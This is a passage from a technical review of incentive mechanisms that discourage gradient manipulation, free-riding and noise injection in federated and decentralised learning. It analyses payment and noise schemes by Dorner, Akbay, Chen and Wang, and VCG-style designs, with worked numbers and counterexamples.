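Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, turned this situation into a game. N firms each hold a sample and want to estimate the same mean. Let τ² be the expected squared error of a firm that uses only its own sample. Firm i sends its sample mean plus cᵢ · ξᵢ, where ξᵢ is random with mean zero and variance 1, and it may also add an offset. The server returns the average of the messages. Each firm then removes its own manipulation from that average and mixes the result with its own sample mean, to which it gives a weight β. Its reward is

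(average squared error of the other firms) − ω · (its own squared error),

where ω says how much the firm cares about its own accuracy compared with its rivals' failure.

Let D = Σⱼ≠ᵢ cⱼ²/N² be the noise that the rivals have put into the average, and let Q = τ²(1 − 1/N). Firm i does best to choose β = D/(D+Q), and its squared error is then

τ²/N + D · Q/(D + Q).

With ten honest firms and τ² = 1, each firm has an error of 0.1. If one firm adds noise of variance 90, then D = 0.9 for the other nine. They give their own data a weight of one half, and their error rises to 0.55, while the cheater's error stays at 0.1. If all ten firms add that much noise, each has an error of 0.91, only slightly below the error of 1 it could have achieved alone.

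As long as D is finite, β is below 1, so every firm still puts some weight on the server's average. Each firm can therefore hurt its rivals a little more by adding a little more noise, at no loss to itself. Dorner and colleagues conclude that, with finite manipulation, the game has no Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no single player gains by deviating), even if firms may randomise. Infinite noise would make the average useless to everyone.

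In practice, firms may not dare to send implausible messages, which would limit the noise they add. If the noise variance is capped and firms add no offsets, every firm adds as much noise as the cap allows. With a cap of τ², ten firms end up with an error of 2/11, or about 0.18. In this example, a crude check for implausible messages therefore preserves most of the benefit of collaboration, although it does not stop any firm from cheating.

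### A charge for distance from the average

Nobody can check whether a firm's message is true, but the server can compare it with the other messages. Economists call payment schemes of this kind peer prediction. Dorner and colleagues charge firm i

C · ( ‖mᵢ − m̄‖² − (1/(N−1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ ‖mⱼ − m̄‖² ),

where mᵢ is its message and m̄ the average of all messages. The second part hands each firm's charge to the others in equal shares, so the payments sum to zero, as in the payment rule against scaling.

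To see what C has to be, let one firm add noise of variance c². Each rival's squared error rises by at most c²/N², and so does the firm's reward. Its own squared distance from m̄ rises by (N−1)²c²/N², and each rival's by c²/N², because the noise has moved m̄ too. The net charge therefore goes up by

C · ((N−1)² − 1) · c²/N²,

which exceeds the gain whenever C > 1/((N−1)² − 1). The same condition rules out offsets when the others are honest. For ten firms the threshold is 1/80, or 0.0125. At exactly that value, the firm that adds noise of variance 90 gains 0.9 from its rivals' errors and pays 0.9 for it. For three firms the threshold is 1/3, and with two no constant is large enough, because two messages are always equally far from their average and the payments cancel.

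The threshold does not depend on the variance of the data, since the gain and the charge both grow in proportion to c², but the server must know how much money a unit of error is worth. Above the threshold, honesty is a Nash equilibrium in which each firm's expected payment is zero. A firm prefers joining to staying out if N > 2, the others are honest and ω exceeds N/(N−1)², which is about 0.12 for ten firms.

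Dishonest equilibria also exist, but Dorner and colleagues argue that firms would find them hard to coordinate on and that they give less total reward when ω is at least 1. Collusion is a more serious worry. Each firm is charged according to its distance from the average, so a coalition large enough to move the average can reduce its own charges, and if all firms add the same offset, nobody pays anything. The paper doesn't prove that the rule resists coalitions, though Dorner and colleagues expect it to withstand small ones.

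### Noisy answers instead of money, and a corrected theorem

Competitors may be unable or unwilling to pay each other. For that case, Dorner and colleagues have the server add random noise of variance C‖mᵢ − m̄‖² to the average it sends firm i. A firm whose message is far from the others gets a less accurate average, which reduces its reward much as the charge did.

The first versions of the paper contained an error in the theorem about this scheme. It was found when a language model was used to try to formalise the results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem did not account for a firm that sets β = 1, meaning that it ignores the server's answer and relies on its own sample. Noise in the answer cannot hurt such a firm. Whatever the value of ω, the firm therefore gains by adding unlimited noise to its message, because its rivals' errors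 grow without limit while its own stays at τ².

The corrected theorem says that honesty is an equilibrium only if firms are restricted to

β < 1 − 1/√(C · ω · (N−1)² · (1+C)).

Dorner and colleagues point out that a larger C can bring this limit as close to 1 as desired, and that the limit may hold naturally if firms insist on at least a small improvement from the collaboration.

But a larger C also adds noise to the answers of honest firms, whose messages differ from the average by chance. With τ² = 1, an honest firm's error under this scheme is 1/N + (1 − 1/N) · C/(1+C). For ten firms with ω = 1, setting C = 0.025, twice the minimum, gives an error of 0.12, but the theorem then covers only firms with β below about 0.31. Covering β up to 0.9 takes a C of about 0.72, which raises the error to 0.48 and removes about 42% of the benefit of collaboration. With 100 firms, C ≈ 0.01 is enough to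 cover the same range, and the error rises only from 0.01 to 0.02. Large groups therefore lose much less of the benefit than small ones. The version with money needs no such limit on β, because a firm cannot avoid a payment by ignoring the server.

Formal checking is good at finding errors of this kind, where an otherwise sound argument is missing a condition. *KAPPA* (2026) describes language-model agents that used Lean to check three statistics papers with known corrections. The agents found every error the corrections list, without a false alarm, and nine problems that no correction mentions, including two false theorems.

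### Noise over many rounds of SGD

The theorem for training makes stronger assumptions than the one for a single average. All participants draw fresh examples from the same distribution in every round, so their honest gradients agree on average. The loss is smooth and μ-strongly convex, and after each step the server projects the model onto a bounded region that contains the minimiser and where the slope of the loss is at most H. The gradient noise must also vary smoothly with the model. A cheater may add only zero-mean noise, and it fixes the noise level c_t for each round in advance, so it cannot react to the progress of training.

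The reward may be any function of the participants' final losses that changes by at most K times the sum of the changes in those losses. With step size 4/(μ(η+t)) for a suitable constant η, and a charge C_t‖mᵢ(t) − m̄(t)‖² per round, redistributed as before, Dorner and colleagues prove that no rational participant adds more noise than

c_t ≤ 8HKN / (C_t · (N−2) · μ · √(η+T)),

whatever the others do. A designer who wants the noise level to stay below δ sets C_t accordingly. The expected excess loss after T rounds is then of order (1 + σ² + δ²)/(NT), plus a term of order 1/T². This is the honest rate with δ² added to the variance. Unlike the corresponding bound for scaled gradients in the previous section, it is sound, because noise of mean zero creates no error floor.

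For well-behaved rewards the constant is far larger than it needs to be. Suppose the loss is a parabola and a participant gains its rivals' average loss. Noise of variance c² in one round displaces the final model by an amount whose variance is at most about 16c²/(μ²N²(η+T)²), so the expected loss rises by at most 8c²/(μN²(η+T)²). The charge rises by C(N−2)c²/N. Honesty is then exactly optimal once

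C > 8/(μ · N · (N−2) · (η+T)²).

For ten participants, 10,000 rounds and μ = 1, this is about one billionth. The theorem, with H, K and δ also equal to 1, requires about 0.1. It treats the gain from noise as proportional to c, which can happen when the reward has kinks. If the reward is linear in the loss, the gain is proportional to c².

The size of the constant matters to honest participants with unusual data. The theorem's C_t shrinks like 1/√T, but over T rounds a participant whose gradients always differ from the others' pays a total that grows like √T. The theorem assumes identical data, so its analysis leaves this out. Dorner and colleagues warn that people with unusual data might stay away even though their data would help the model most, and that payments that depend on luck are hard to justify when the participants are individuals. They recommend keeping the constants small and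 applying the scheme only to firms.

The SGD theorem does not cover offsets. The paper argues that a server could shift its estimate to neutralise any fixed-direction attack at equilibrium, but the server would have to know the direction. The participant in the first section that computes its gradients as if its minimiser were elsewhere makes this kind of attack, and the theorem does not deter it.

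### Two simulations

Dorner and colleagues tested the charge on neural networks, whose losses are not convex. One network classified handwritten characters from FeMNIST, which records who wrote each character, and each of about 3,600 writers acted as a participant. The other predicted the sentiment of tweets, using a small classifier on top of a fixed language model. In each of 10,650 rounds, the server averaged the gradients of three randomly chosen participants and took a step of constant size. Without manipulation, test accuracy reached 86% on the characters and 68% on the tweets.

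One third of the participants then added noise, at a level the researchers varied, while the others stayed honest. The reward was the final model's test loss minus net payments, so participants gained from a bad model. Without charges, adding more noise increased the reward. On FeMNIST, noise at level 9 raised the loss by 0.042. The tweet classifier was more sensitive to noise, and its loss rose by 0.079 at level 5.

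On FeMNIST, a constant of 0.00005 was enough to make level 9 unprofitable. With a constant of 0.0002, 90% of honest participants paid less than 0.006 on average over ten runs, about a seventh of the damage that level 9 did. The tweet classifier needed a larger constant. On both tasks, the optimal amount of noise was close to zero once the constant was large enough.

Replacing the average with a median reduced the damage at any given noise level, but a participant could still do as much damage as before by adding more noise, so it had a reason to do so. Penalizing participants for their distance from the median removed that reason. These results measure one group's best response while the other groups' behavior stays fixed. Some FeMNIST runs broke down numerically above noise level 6 because the simulations omitted the projection step from the theorem.

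### Participants that compute less

A participant can also make its gradient noisier by computing it from fewer examples, which takes less work. If σ² now denotes the variance of a gradient computed from a single example, a batch of S examples gives a gradient of variance σ²/S. Suppose a server asks ten participants for batches of 8. The average of their gradients has variance σ²/80. If one participant uses a single example instead, the variance goes up by a factor of 1.7, and if all ten do, by a factor of 8. The server receives only the gradients, so it cannot count how many examples each participant used.

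*Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Cost-Sensitive and Strategic Agents* (Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu, 2022) reports a linear regression in which the server chose its step size for batches of 8. Smaller batches can do more than slow training down, and here they made some runs diverge. Batches larger than requested helped little, because the server did not know that it could have taken longer steps.

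Their remedy is a reward. Let h(S) be the cost of a batch of S examples, which rises with S at a rate that never falls, and let ν be the batch size that the server wants. Participant i receives

h(ν) + h′(ν) · ( ν · N/(N−1) − (ν²/σ²) · ‖gᵢ − ḡ₋ᵢ‖² ),

where h′ is the slope of h and ḡ₋ᵢ is the average gradient of the others. This reference gradient stands in for the true one, which the server does not know. If the others all use batches of ν, the expected squared distance is σ²/S + σ²/((N−1)ν), and the expected reward simplifies to

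h(ν) + ν · h′(ν) · (1 − ν/S).

Subtracting the cost h(S) and setting the derivative to zero gives ν²h′(ν)/S² = h′(S), which holds only at S = ν. In the experiments, the cost was h(S) = S + 1 and the server asked for 8. The formulas give the following.

| Batch size | Expected reward | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −15 | 3 | −18 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 16 | 13 | 17 | −4 |

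In a simulation with ten participants and 250 repetitions, the reward for a batch size of 8 was indeed 9, and there was no reward for any other batch size. Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu call the mechanism budget balanced, meaning that an obedient participant receives exactly its cost. The server pays 90 per round in this simulation, so payments do not sum to zero, unlike those in Dorner's scheme.

Exact compensation leaves a participant indifferent between working and leaving. In a second equilibrium, nobody takes part, because a lone participant would have no one to be compared with and would get no reward.

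The more serious objection is that the model lets participants choose only a batch size and assumes they compute an honest gradient from it. The reward depends on closeness to the others' messages, which a participant can achieve without computing a gradient. Near the end of training, the true gradient is almost zero, so a participant that sends zeros earns about 17 per round, against 9 for an honest batch of 8, because the zeros carry no sampling noise. Earlier in training, it can send the previous round's average gradient, which it can recover from two successive models if it knows the step size. This earns about 16 as long as the gradient changes little between rounds. If all ten participants send zeros, each earns almost 18 and training stalls. The penalty on distance from the average has the same weakness, since it rewards anyone whose message is closer to the average than an honest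 one would be.

The reward formula contains σ², which changes during training and which the server would have to estimate from the gradients it receives. Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu used such an estimate in their experiments but left its analysis to future work. There is also no theory of which ν is cheapest. In the linear regression, a batch of 1 cost only 2 per participant per round but had the highest total cost because training took so long. A batch of 16 was fastest but expensive, and batches of 4 or 8 were best. In a logistic regression on health survey data from 400,000 adults, the cheapest choice was 2.

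### Paying by track record

Training has many rounds, so a server can also make a participant's reward depend on its behaviour in earlier rounds. *Distributed Learning with Strategic Users* (Akbay and Zhang, 2022) models each round as a game. A participant either cooperates by sending its gradient, with some noise added for privacy, or defects by sending only noise. The server either pays it an amount r or pays nothing. Cooperating costs the participant k, so in a single round it is always better off defecting.

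The server answers with a zero-determinant strategy, a kind that Press and Dyson introduced in 2012. It fixes a linear relation between the long-run payoffs of the two players, whatever the other player does. One of the strategies in the experiments shows how. The server pays with probability 0.1, plus 0.3 if the participant cooperates in this round, plus 0.4 if the server paid in the last round. If a participant cooperates in a fraction b of all rounds, it receives payment in a fraction 1/6 + b/2 of them, regardless of the order in which it cooperates and defects. Its average gain per round is

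r/6 + b · (r/2 − k).

At r = 2k the server has fixed the participant's income, so the participant has no reason to prefer either action. At any higher r, the participant does best by cooperating fully and cannot gain by timing its actions strategically.

The server has to guess who cooperated, although the argument so far assumes that it knows. In Akbay and Zhang's scheme, it compares each message with an estimate ĝ of the true gradient. It counts a message as cooperative if the message's inner product with ĝ exceeds half the squared length of ĝ, which means that the message is closer to ĝ than to zero. The server adjusts its payment probabilities to make up for the expected number of wrong guesses, which makes it harsher towards apparent defectors.

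The estimate ĝ is the sum of all messages divided by the expected number of cooperators. If participants cooperate more or less often than the server expects, ĝ has the right direction but its length is off by a factor of 1 + ζ. In the recursion from the first section, this error is proportional to the gradient, so it changes the speed of training but not its limit. For smooth losses, convex or not, Akbay and Zhang prove that the average squared gradient falls to a floor that shrinks with the number of participants, and that both the floor and the remaining term grow as |ζ| approaches 1.

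The server has to know the participants' strategies to compute ĝ, which is a strong assumption when those participants may be defecting. The theory behind the server's guesses also requires the estimated gradient to be at least twice as long as the standard deviation of the noise along it. When it is exactly twice as long, about 16% of defectors already pass as cooperative. Close to the minimiser, where the gradient vanishes, the guesses are little better than chance. Akbay and Zhang acknowledge this second problem and propose a classifier that also uses the length of the messages.

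The experiments used 50 participants on two tasks, particle-physics classification and handwritten digit recognition. Training converged against every participant strategy tried. It was slowest against Pavlov, which cooperates after being rewarded for cooperating or punished for defecting. Participants using Pavlov react to every wrong guess, and their rate of cooperation declined over time on the physics task. Training tolerated a good deal of defection, but the strategies were fixed, so the experiments did not test whether self-interested participants would learn to cooperate.

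### Free access and later work

In both schemes by Akbay and his co-authors, participants want only the money, not the model. Participants who do want the model have even more reason to free-ride, because they get it whether or not they contribute. Suppose each of N participants has an error of σ²/n when the group has n examples in total, and bears a cost q for each example it contributes. A participant on its own collects σ/√q examples. In a group, everyone stops contributing once the total reaches that same number, because another example would then cost its contributor more than it would reduce that contributor's error. Ten participants therefore collect no more data than one would, although about 3.2 times as many examples would be best for the group. If their costs differ slightly, only the participant with the lowest cost contributes.

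Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, found the same catastrophic free-riding in a general model. Under their remedy, accuracy shaping, the server gives each participant a model whose accuracy depends on what that participant contributed, so no payments are needed. Dorner's noisy answers use the same idea to encourage honesty instead of effort.

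Later work has mostly relaxed the assumption that everyone's data are alike. When data differ, it matters who contributes as well as how much. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) shows that an equilibrium in which nobody randomises may then not exist, and that the best equilibrium can cost arbitrarily more than cooperation. Computing the cheapest set of contributions is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm for it is likely to exist. The paper's method approximates that set and pays each participant exactly what its contribution costs. Within a broad class of payment rules based on contributions, only this one gives nobody a reason to lie.

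The weak point of rewards for closeness is that participants can fabricate contributions. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) addresses this by having the server score each participant's dataset against the others'. The score determines how much of the others' data the participant benefits from, which makes truthful reporting an equilibrium. However, participants must hand over their datasets, which federated learning was meant to make unnecessary.

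Earlier work on participants who add noise to their gradients or scale them did not cover data that differ between participants, losses that are convex but not strongly convex, or training without a central server. Chakarov and colleagues handled differing data for strongly convex losses. Chen and Wang address the other two cases with payments between neighbours, and prove that a participant's total gain from manipulation stays finite however long training runs.

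## Payments between neighbours when there is no server

The payment rules of Chakarov and colleagues and of Dorner and colleagues need a server that sees every message, sets the charges and passes the money on. The gossip setting has no such server, and participants receive their neighbours' models but never their gradients. Chen and Wang designed a rule that uses only those models to set payments, which neighbours settle among themselves.

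### What a neighbour can see

As in the first section, participant i may use mᵢ = a·gᵢ + c·ξ in place of gᵢ, and it chooses the scaling factor a ≥ 1 and the noise level c separately in every round. Its reward again changes by at most K times the distance the final model moves.

The gossip update splits the movement of a participant's model into two parts:

xᵢ(t+1) − xᵢ(t) = qᵢ(t) − γ_t · mᵢ(t), with qᵢ(t) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)).

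The first part, qᵢ, is the change due to averaging, and the second is the gradient step. A neighbour of i knows the whole movement but usually cannot separate the parts, because qᵢ also depends on the models of i's other neighbours. In the ring of five, i's two neighbours are not linked to each other, so neither can recover mᵢ and charge i for the length of its message, as Chakarov's server does.

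### The payment rule step by step

Chen and Wang run the following steps for every pair of linked participants i and j in every round t.

1. The two exchange their new models, as they would anyway. Each now holds the last three models of both.
2. Both compute Dᵢ(t) = ‖xᵢ(t+1) − 2xᵢ(t) + xᵢ(t−1)‖² and the same quantity Dⱼ(t) for j.
3. The one with the larger value pays the other C_t times the difference.

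The coefficient C_t follows a schedule fixed in advance. Suppose C_t = 100 and three participants in a line have squared second differences of 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. The first pays the middle one 5, and the middle one pays the last 3, so their net positions are −5, +2 and +3. Net positions always sum to zero because every transfer has a payer and a receiver.

Both sides compute the bill from the same six models, so they must arrive at the same amount. This assumes that each participant sends the same model to all its neighbours, which a Byzantine participant need not do. Participants submit no separate report that they could falsify, so a participant can change its bill only by changing the models it passes on, which also changes the training. Even when both sides agree on the amount, there is no third party to enforce payment, and the only sanction against a neighbour who won't pay is to stop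 exchanging models.

### Why a second difference

The expression inside Dᵢ is the change in the model's movement from one round to the next:

qᵢ(t) − qᵢ(t−1) − γ_t · mᵢ(t) + γ_{t−1} · mᵢ(t−1).

An honest participant with unusual data has a large gradient even at the end of training, because the common minimiser does not minimise its own loss. Its gradient step and the averaging step then nearly cancel, and both stay almost the same from round to round. Its second difference is therefore close to zero, and it pays almost nothing. Under the server's charge on long messages, the participant with mean 10, training with four others with mean 0, paid 16 over the run for the same honest behaviour.

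A sudden push stands out in a participant's second difference. If the participant adds a vector of length h to its message in one round, the second difference changes by γ_t·h. Chen and Wang bound the honest squared second difference by a constant times γ_t²γ_{t−1}², which becomes negligible next to γ_t²h² as the step size shrinks. Their corresponding bound for the first difference is of order γ_t², the same order as γ_t²h².

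### From one round to a whole run

The step size is γ_t = γ₀/(t+1)^v, and the designer also picks a tolerance δ and a sequence κ_t = 1/(t+1)^r. The conditions are ½ < v < ⅔ and 1−v < r < v. In round t, a push of root-mean-square length h changes the final reward by at most about K·√(6d_t)·γ_t·h, where d_t limits how much the later rounds can magnify the push. The extra charge is at least half of C_t·γ_t²·h² for each neighbour, less the small honest background. Gains grow linearly in h and charges quadratically, as under the server's rules, so large pushes lose money. With

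C_t = 4K·√(6d_t) / (n·γ_t·κ_t·δ),

where n is the smallest number of neighbours anyone has, the lemma says that no profitable push is longer than κ_t·δ. The limit on cheating thus tightens as training goes on, whereas under the server's rules it stays at δ.

The charge has to grow for that. The factor d_t stays between 1 and a constant, so C_t grows like t^(v+r), slightly faster than t. (The formula for d_t in the paper has part of the exponent standing outside it, which would give growth like t^(r+½) and a charge of zero in the last round. The derivation puts it inside.)

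Two theorems build on the lemma. For μ-strongly convex losses, every participant's model satisfies, up to constants,

E‖xᵢ(T) − x⋆‖² ≤ L²(σ² + δ²) / (μ(1−ρ)² · T^v).

For convex losses whose slope never exceeds M, the excess loss averaged over the rounds is at most of order

L²(σ² + M² + δ²) / ((1−ρ)² · T^(1−v)).

There is no error floor in either. The incentive theorem says that a participant's total gain from cheating, when all others are truthful, stays below a number of order

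K·δ·(v+r)/(v+r−1),

however long the run. The reason is that the pushes the lemma still allows add up to Σ γ_t·κ_t·δ, and this sum converges because v+r exceeds 1. The last factor is about 18 for v = 0.55 and r = 0.51, the exponents in one of the experiments, and about 4.4 for v = 0.65 and r = 0.64.

### What it costs in speed

With honest participants, the error of distributed SGD shrinks as 1/T on strongly convex losses and 1/√T on convex ones. The exponents here are lower, so convergence is slower. No choice of v gives good rates for both kinds of loss, because raising v speeds up convergence on strongly convex losses and slows it on the others. The table shows how many times longer a run must be to cut the error a hundredfold.

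| Loss | Honest benchmark | v = 0.55 | v = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 100 | about 4,300 | about 1,200 |
| Convex | 10,000 | about 28,000 | about 520,000 |

The slowdown comes from the step sizes. An honest run with a step of order t^(−v) also ends with a squared distance of order T^(−v), since the variance of the last model is proportional to the current step size. For honest gradients on strongly convex losses, averaging the models of all rounds is known to restore the 1/T rate, but the theorem is about the last model. The upper limit of ⅔ on v seems to be a convenience. The proof uses it to guarantee that v ≤ 2r, and that part of the proof would also work for a larger v if r were above v/2.

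The bounds contain no factor 1/N, so they do not show that adding participants speeds up training, although gossip SGD with honest participants eventually gains the full factor. The proof also requires γ₀ to be small in proportion to δ, so a stricter tolerance means smaller steps from the start.

### Steady scaling escapes the charge

The lemma covers a push in a single round, assuming the participant's previous two models were honest. In practice, a participant who cheats by scaling does so round after round, and the second difference then works against the designer.

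Suppose two participants have losses x and −x, with no sampling noise and averaging weights of ½. The average loss is zero everywhere, and honest training leaves the mean model where it started. If the first participant doubles its gradient in every round, which is a permitted action (a = 2), the mean model moves down by γ_t/2 per round. With a constant step size γ, both models soon move at a constant speed, so their second differences are zero. The cheater pays 3·C₀·γ² in the first round and nothing after that, while its own loss keeps falling.

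Shrinking step sizes do not change the outcome. With γ_t = 0.1/(t+1)^0.55, the cheater pays in the first two rounds and then receives tiny sums from its honest neighbour. Its loss is about 7 lower after 10,000 rounds and about 56 lower after a million. All the stated conditions of the incentive theorem hold, because the losses are convex with bounded slope, the reward of −x also has bounded slope, and the other participant is always truthful. The gain still grows without limit, like T^(1−v), which contradicts the theorem.

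On strongly convex losses the gain is bounded, but the error floor returns. In the example with private means 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, if the first participant scales its gradients by 3 without noise, the models settle near 4.29 instead of 2. Once the models stop changing, every second difference is zero and nobody pays. The participant's earlier payments depend on how abruptly it began scaling. A jump from a = 1 to a = 3 adds at least 2² = 4, in units of (γ·‖∇fᵢ‖)², to its squared second differences. Raising a by 0.01 per round over 200 rounds adds at most 200 · 0.01² = 0.02.

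For a single round the charge does work. Scaling one message by a raises the expected Dᵢ by about

γ_t² · [ (a−1)²·‖∇fᵢ‖² + (a²−1)·σ² ].

If the scaling continues, the first term disappears, because the scaled gradient is nearly the same in each round and cancels. The second term remains, because a scaled gradient carries *a* times the sampling noise, which is new in each round and does not cancel. So in practice it is the amplified noise that deters steady scaling. A participant with large batches has little noise to amplify, and one that adds a fixed vector to its gradient, like the participant in the first section that pretended its minimiser was 35, amplifies none.

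There is no obvious small fix. A server cannot tell a scaled gradient from the gradient of a steeper loss, and without extra noise a neighbour cannot either, even over a whole run. A payment rule that uses only the models must therefore charge the same for both. If it charges for steady scaling, honest participants with steep losses or unusual data also pay, as they do under the rule of Chakarov and colleagues. Otherwise, it must let steady scaling go uncharged.

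The two losses x and −x are also a counterexample to a later step in the convex case, where the proof argues that each participant's own loss is the same at all minimisers of the average loss. Every x minimises the average of these two losses, but each gives the first participant a different loss. The step can be repaired, because pushes with a finite sum can move the model only a finite distance, but this repair needs the lemma.

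### Added noise, noisy data and missing gradients

The rule is much stronger against added noise. Adding independent noise of variance c² in one round raises the expected payment by exactly C_t·γ_t²·c² per neighbour in that round, whatever the neighbours do, because the noise's cross terms average to zero. The theorem's assumption that all others are truthful therefore hardly matters for this manipulation.

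However, a participant pays the same for noise it cannot avoid. The bound on the honest second difference treats the gradient estimates at two nearby models as nearly equal. This is true if both estimates use the same examples, but SGD usually draws a fresh batch each round, and then the noise does not cancel. On the ring of five with small steps, independent noise of variance σ² passing through the gossip update gives an honest squared second difference of about 4.3·γ²σ², which is of order γ² rather than the γ⁴ in the proof.

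If everyone's noise is equally large, these amounts cancel on average between neighbours. If one honest participant's gradients have extra variance u, it pays its two neighbours about

7.3 · C_t · γ_t² · u

in total per round. Chen and Wang prove that the expected payment of each round goes to zero. It does, but slowly, like t^(r−v), and the sum over the run grows like T^(1+r−v). At their exponents of 0.55 and 0.51 this is T^0.96, so a run ten times as long costs a participant with small or messy data about nine times as much. The rule also rewards anyone who computes larger batches, which is a useful side effect given that a server cannot count examples.

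The same arithmetic rewards a participant that computes nothing. If it replaces its gradient with zeros, it sends no noise of its own, so on the ring of five it collects about 7.3·C_t·γ_t²·σ² per round from honest neighbours. Chen and Wang argue that free-riding is not profitable, because a zero gradient does not guarantee a smaller second difference than the neighbour's, and the free-rider ends up with a model that fits its data worse. Both points are correct, but the payments still favour the free-rider on average. With the theorem's C_t they grow without limit, while on a strongly convex loss the damage to the free-rider's model is a fixed amount, so in a long enough run the payments exceed the damage. The theorem does not cover this case, because it applies only to scaling factors of at least 1.

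Collusion also costs little, because accomplices can refund each other and the group loses only what it pays to neighbours outside it. If a participant in the ring of five adds noise and colludes with both its neighbours, the second differences at the group's border rise only because of the noise that gets through the averaging. The three together then pay about 6% of what the participant would have paid alone.

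### Two cheaters in a ring of five

Chen and Wang tested the rule on neural networks, whose losses are non-convex, so neither theorem applies. The participants formed the ring of five, and each trained on a differently mixed share of the data. They trained a small convolutional network on FeMNIST, here about 818,000 images, and a two-layer recurrent network on Shakespeare, with about 4 million sequences. Both datasets were also used in the tests of the server's rules.

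In every run, two randomly chosen participants manipulated their gradients and the other three were honest. Without payments, the cheaters' average utility rose with the scaling factor and the noise level. Payments reduced these gains, and with a large enough coefficient honesty was the best choice. When the cheaters picked whatever maximised their utility, training loss rose and test accuracy fell, and payments reversed much of both changes. The paper presents these results as graphs, without numbers for the size of the effects.

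The setting is harder than the theorem's in one way, because it has two cheaters. On a ring of five, they are neighbours in half of all placements. Two neighbours that cheat equally pay each other nothing on average, so each pays only its honest neighbour.

The FeMNIST comparison of training curves also uses a different payment rule from the theorem's. Its coefficient is C_t = 100·(t+1)^0.08, which roughly doubles in 10,000 rounds, while the theorem's would grow about 17,000-fold. With the nearly constant coefficient, the largest push that the lemma's argument cannot rule out grows like t^0.47 instead of shrinking. But honest participants with noisy data are much better off, because their payments fall like t^(−1.02) and the total barely grows. The results are evidence that a modest charge on second differences deters the kinds of cheating tried, but they provide little evidence about the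 growing charge in the theorems. Each cheater in the utility comparisons also used only one scaling factor or noise level at a time, and scaling was costly because it amplified the noise from fresh batches of 32 examples. The experiments did not test a slow start or a fixed offset.

### Paying for the harm done to others

Chen and Wang took their inspiration from an older idea, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. Each participant pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. In the notation used here, the formula in *A Faithful Distributed Implementation of Dual Decomposition and Average Consensus Algorithms* (2013) charges participant i

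Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ(x⋆) − min over x of Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ(x).

The first sum is what the others lose at the model chosen for everyone, and the second is what they would lose at the model best for them alone. Participant i cannot influence the second sum, so its own loss plus its payment equals the group's total loss minus a constant. It therefore does best by helping the algorithm minimise that total, which it does by reporting its true loss function. The argument holds for any kind of misreport, including scaling, fixed offsets and invented data. It also holds whether or not the others are truthful, as *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency* (2026) proves for its version. The neighbour payments offer no guarantee this strong.

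With private means 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 and squared errors, training ends at the model 2. The four participants with mean 0 lose 4 each there, 16 in total, and would lose nothing without the participant with mean 10, so that participant pays 16. The server's charge on long messages took the same amount from it, because that charge also made it bear the others' losses. Each participant with mean 0 pays 1, because the other four lose 76 in total at 2 and would lose 75 at their own optimum of 2.5.

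The VCG bills add up to 20, a quarter of the group's total loss of 80. This money has to leave the group, because if the participants shared it, each would gain from making the others' bills larger. The server's charge and the payments between neighbours, by contrast, keep all the money in the group. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (2022) calls VCG extravagant because it leaves a surplus, but says that it never runs a loss and leaves no participant worse off for joining.

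The bigger obstacle in machine learning is computation. The second sum requires the optimum without participant i, so someone has to solve the full problem and then N more, each leaving out one participant, as *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency* notes. With a hundred participants, that is 101 training runs. Someone must also know all the loss functions. Angeli and Manfredi published a version in 2023 that works with gradients. According to Chen and Wang, it keeps both truthfulness and exact convergence, but it still needs a server, its payments do not sum to zero, and participants must report their loss values so that the payments can be computed. A participant could then train on one loss and report another. Computing payments from the models prevents this, which is the best argument for doing so.

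### Truthfulness through noise

Limiting the effect of each report can discourage lying without payments. Differential privacy, a standard from data protection, requires an algorithm's output to have almost the same probability distribution whether or not one person's data change. *Jointly Private Convex Programming* (2014) credits McSherry and Talwar (2007) with the idea that participants gain little by lying if their reports hardly affect the outcome. They also gain little by reporting accurately, though, so they have little reason to be careful.

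Joint differential privacy is weaker than ordinary differential privacy and restores the reason to report truthfully. An algorithm is ε-jointly differentially private if changing participant i's input changes the probability of any set of outputs for the others by at most a factor of e^ε. Participant i's own output may depend on its input without limit. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, a lie can reduce i's expected loss by at most about 0.1 through its effect on the others. *Approximately Truthful Multi-Agent Optimization Using Cloud-Enforced Joint Differential Privacy* (2015) used a central cloud computer to enforce this condition.

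Chen, Egerstedt and Wang (2025), in *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization*, study a setting with no central computer, where each participant's cost depends on its own decision and on an average over everyone's. In their example, electric cars charge at a price that rises with total demand. A driver who wants to charge after midnight overstates their household demand for those hours. The algorithm then moves another car's charging to the evening, which lowers the price after midnight for the driver who lied. To limit this, participants add random noise to everything they send their neighbours, with a standard deviation that shrinks over time, for example as t^(−0.57). The algorithm is η-truthful, meaning that a participant can lower its expected cost by at most η by lying about its input, and η stays finite even over an infinite run.

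Participants pass on a running total in which new gradient information has weight t^(−w) at iteration t. Chen and colleagues prove exact convergence when the noise shrinks faster than this weight. The noise exponent must be below 1, so w must be below 1 too. But their truthfulness proof needs w above 1, so that all the information a participant contributes has a finite total weight. The information then fades faster than the noise that covers it, and the algorithm no longer settles exactly on the optimum. Chen and Wang consider this loss of accuracy the main drawback of the approach.

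A more basic difficulty is that joint privacy loses its advantage when participants train one shared model. It is weaker than ordinary differential privacy because it lets participant i's own output depend on i's data, as when each car gets its own charging schedule, and restricts only the others' outputs. In distributed SGD all participants end with practically the same model, so if the others' copies hardly depend on i's data, neither does i's own, and joint privacy reduces to ordinary differential privacy.

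Where joint privacy does apply, it also withstands collusion, which payments do not. But Chen and colleagues point out that without payments, participants have less reason to take part, and some may prefer to ignore the algorithm and decide for themselves.

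## Byzantine participants against the plain average

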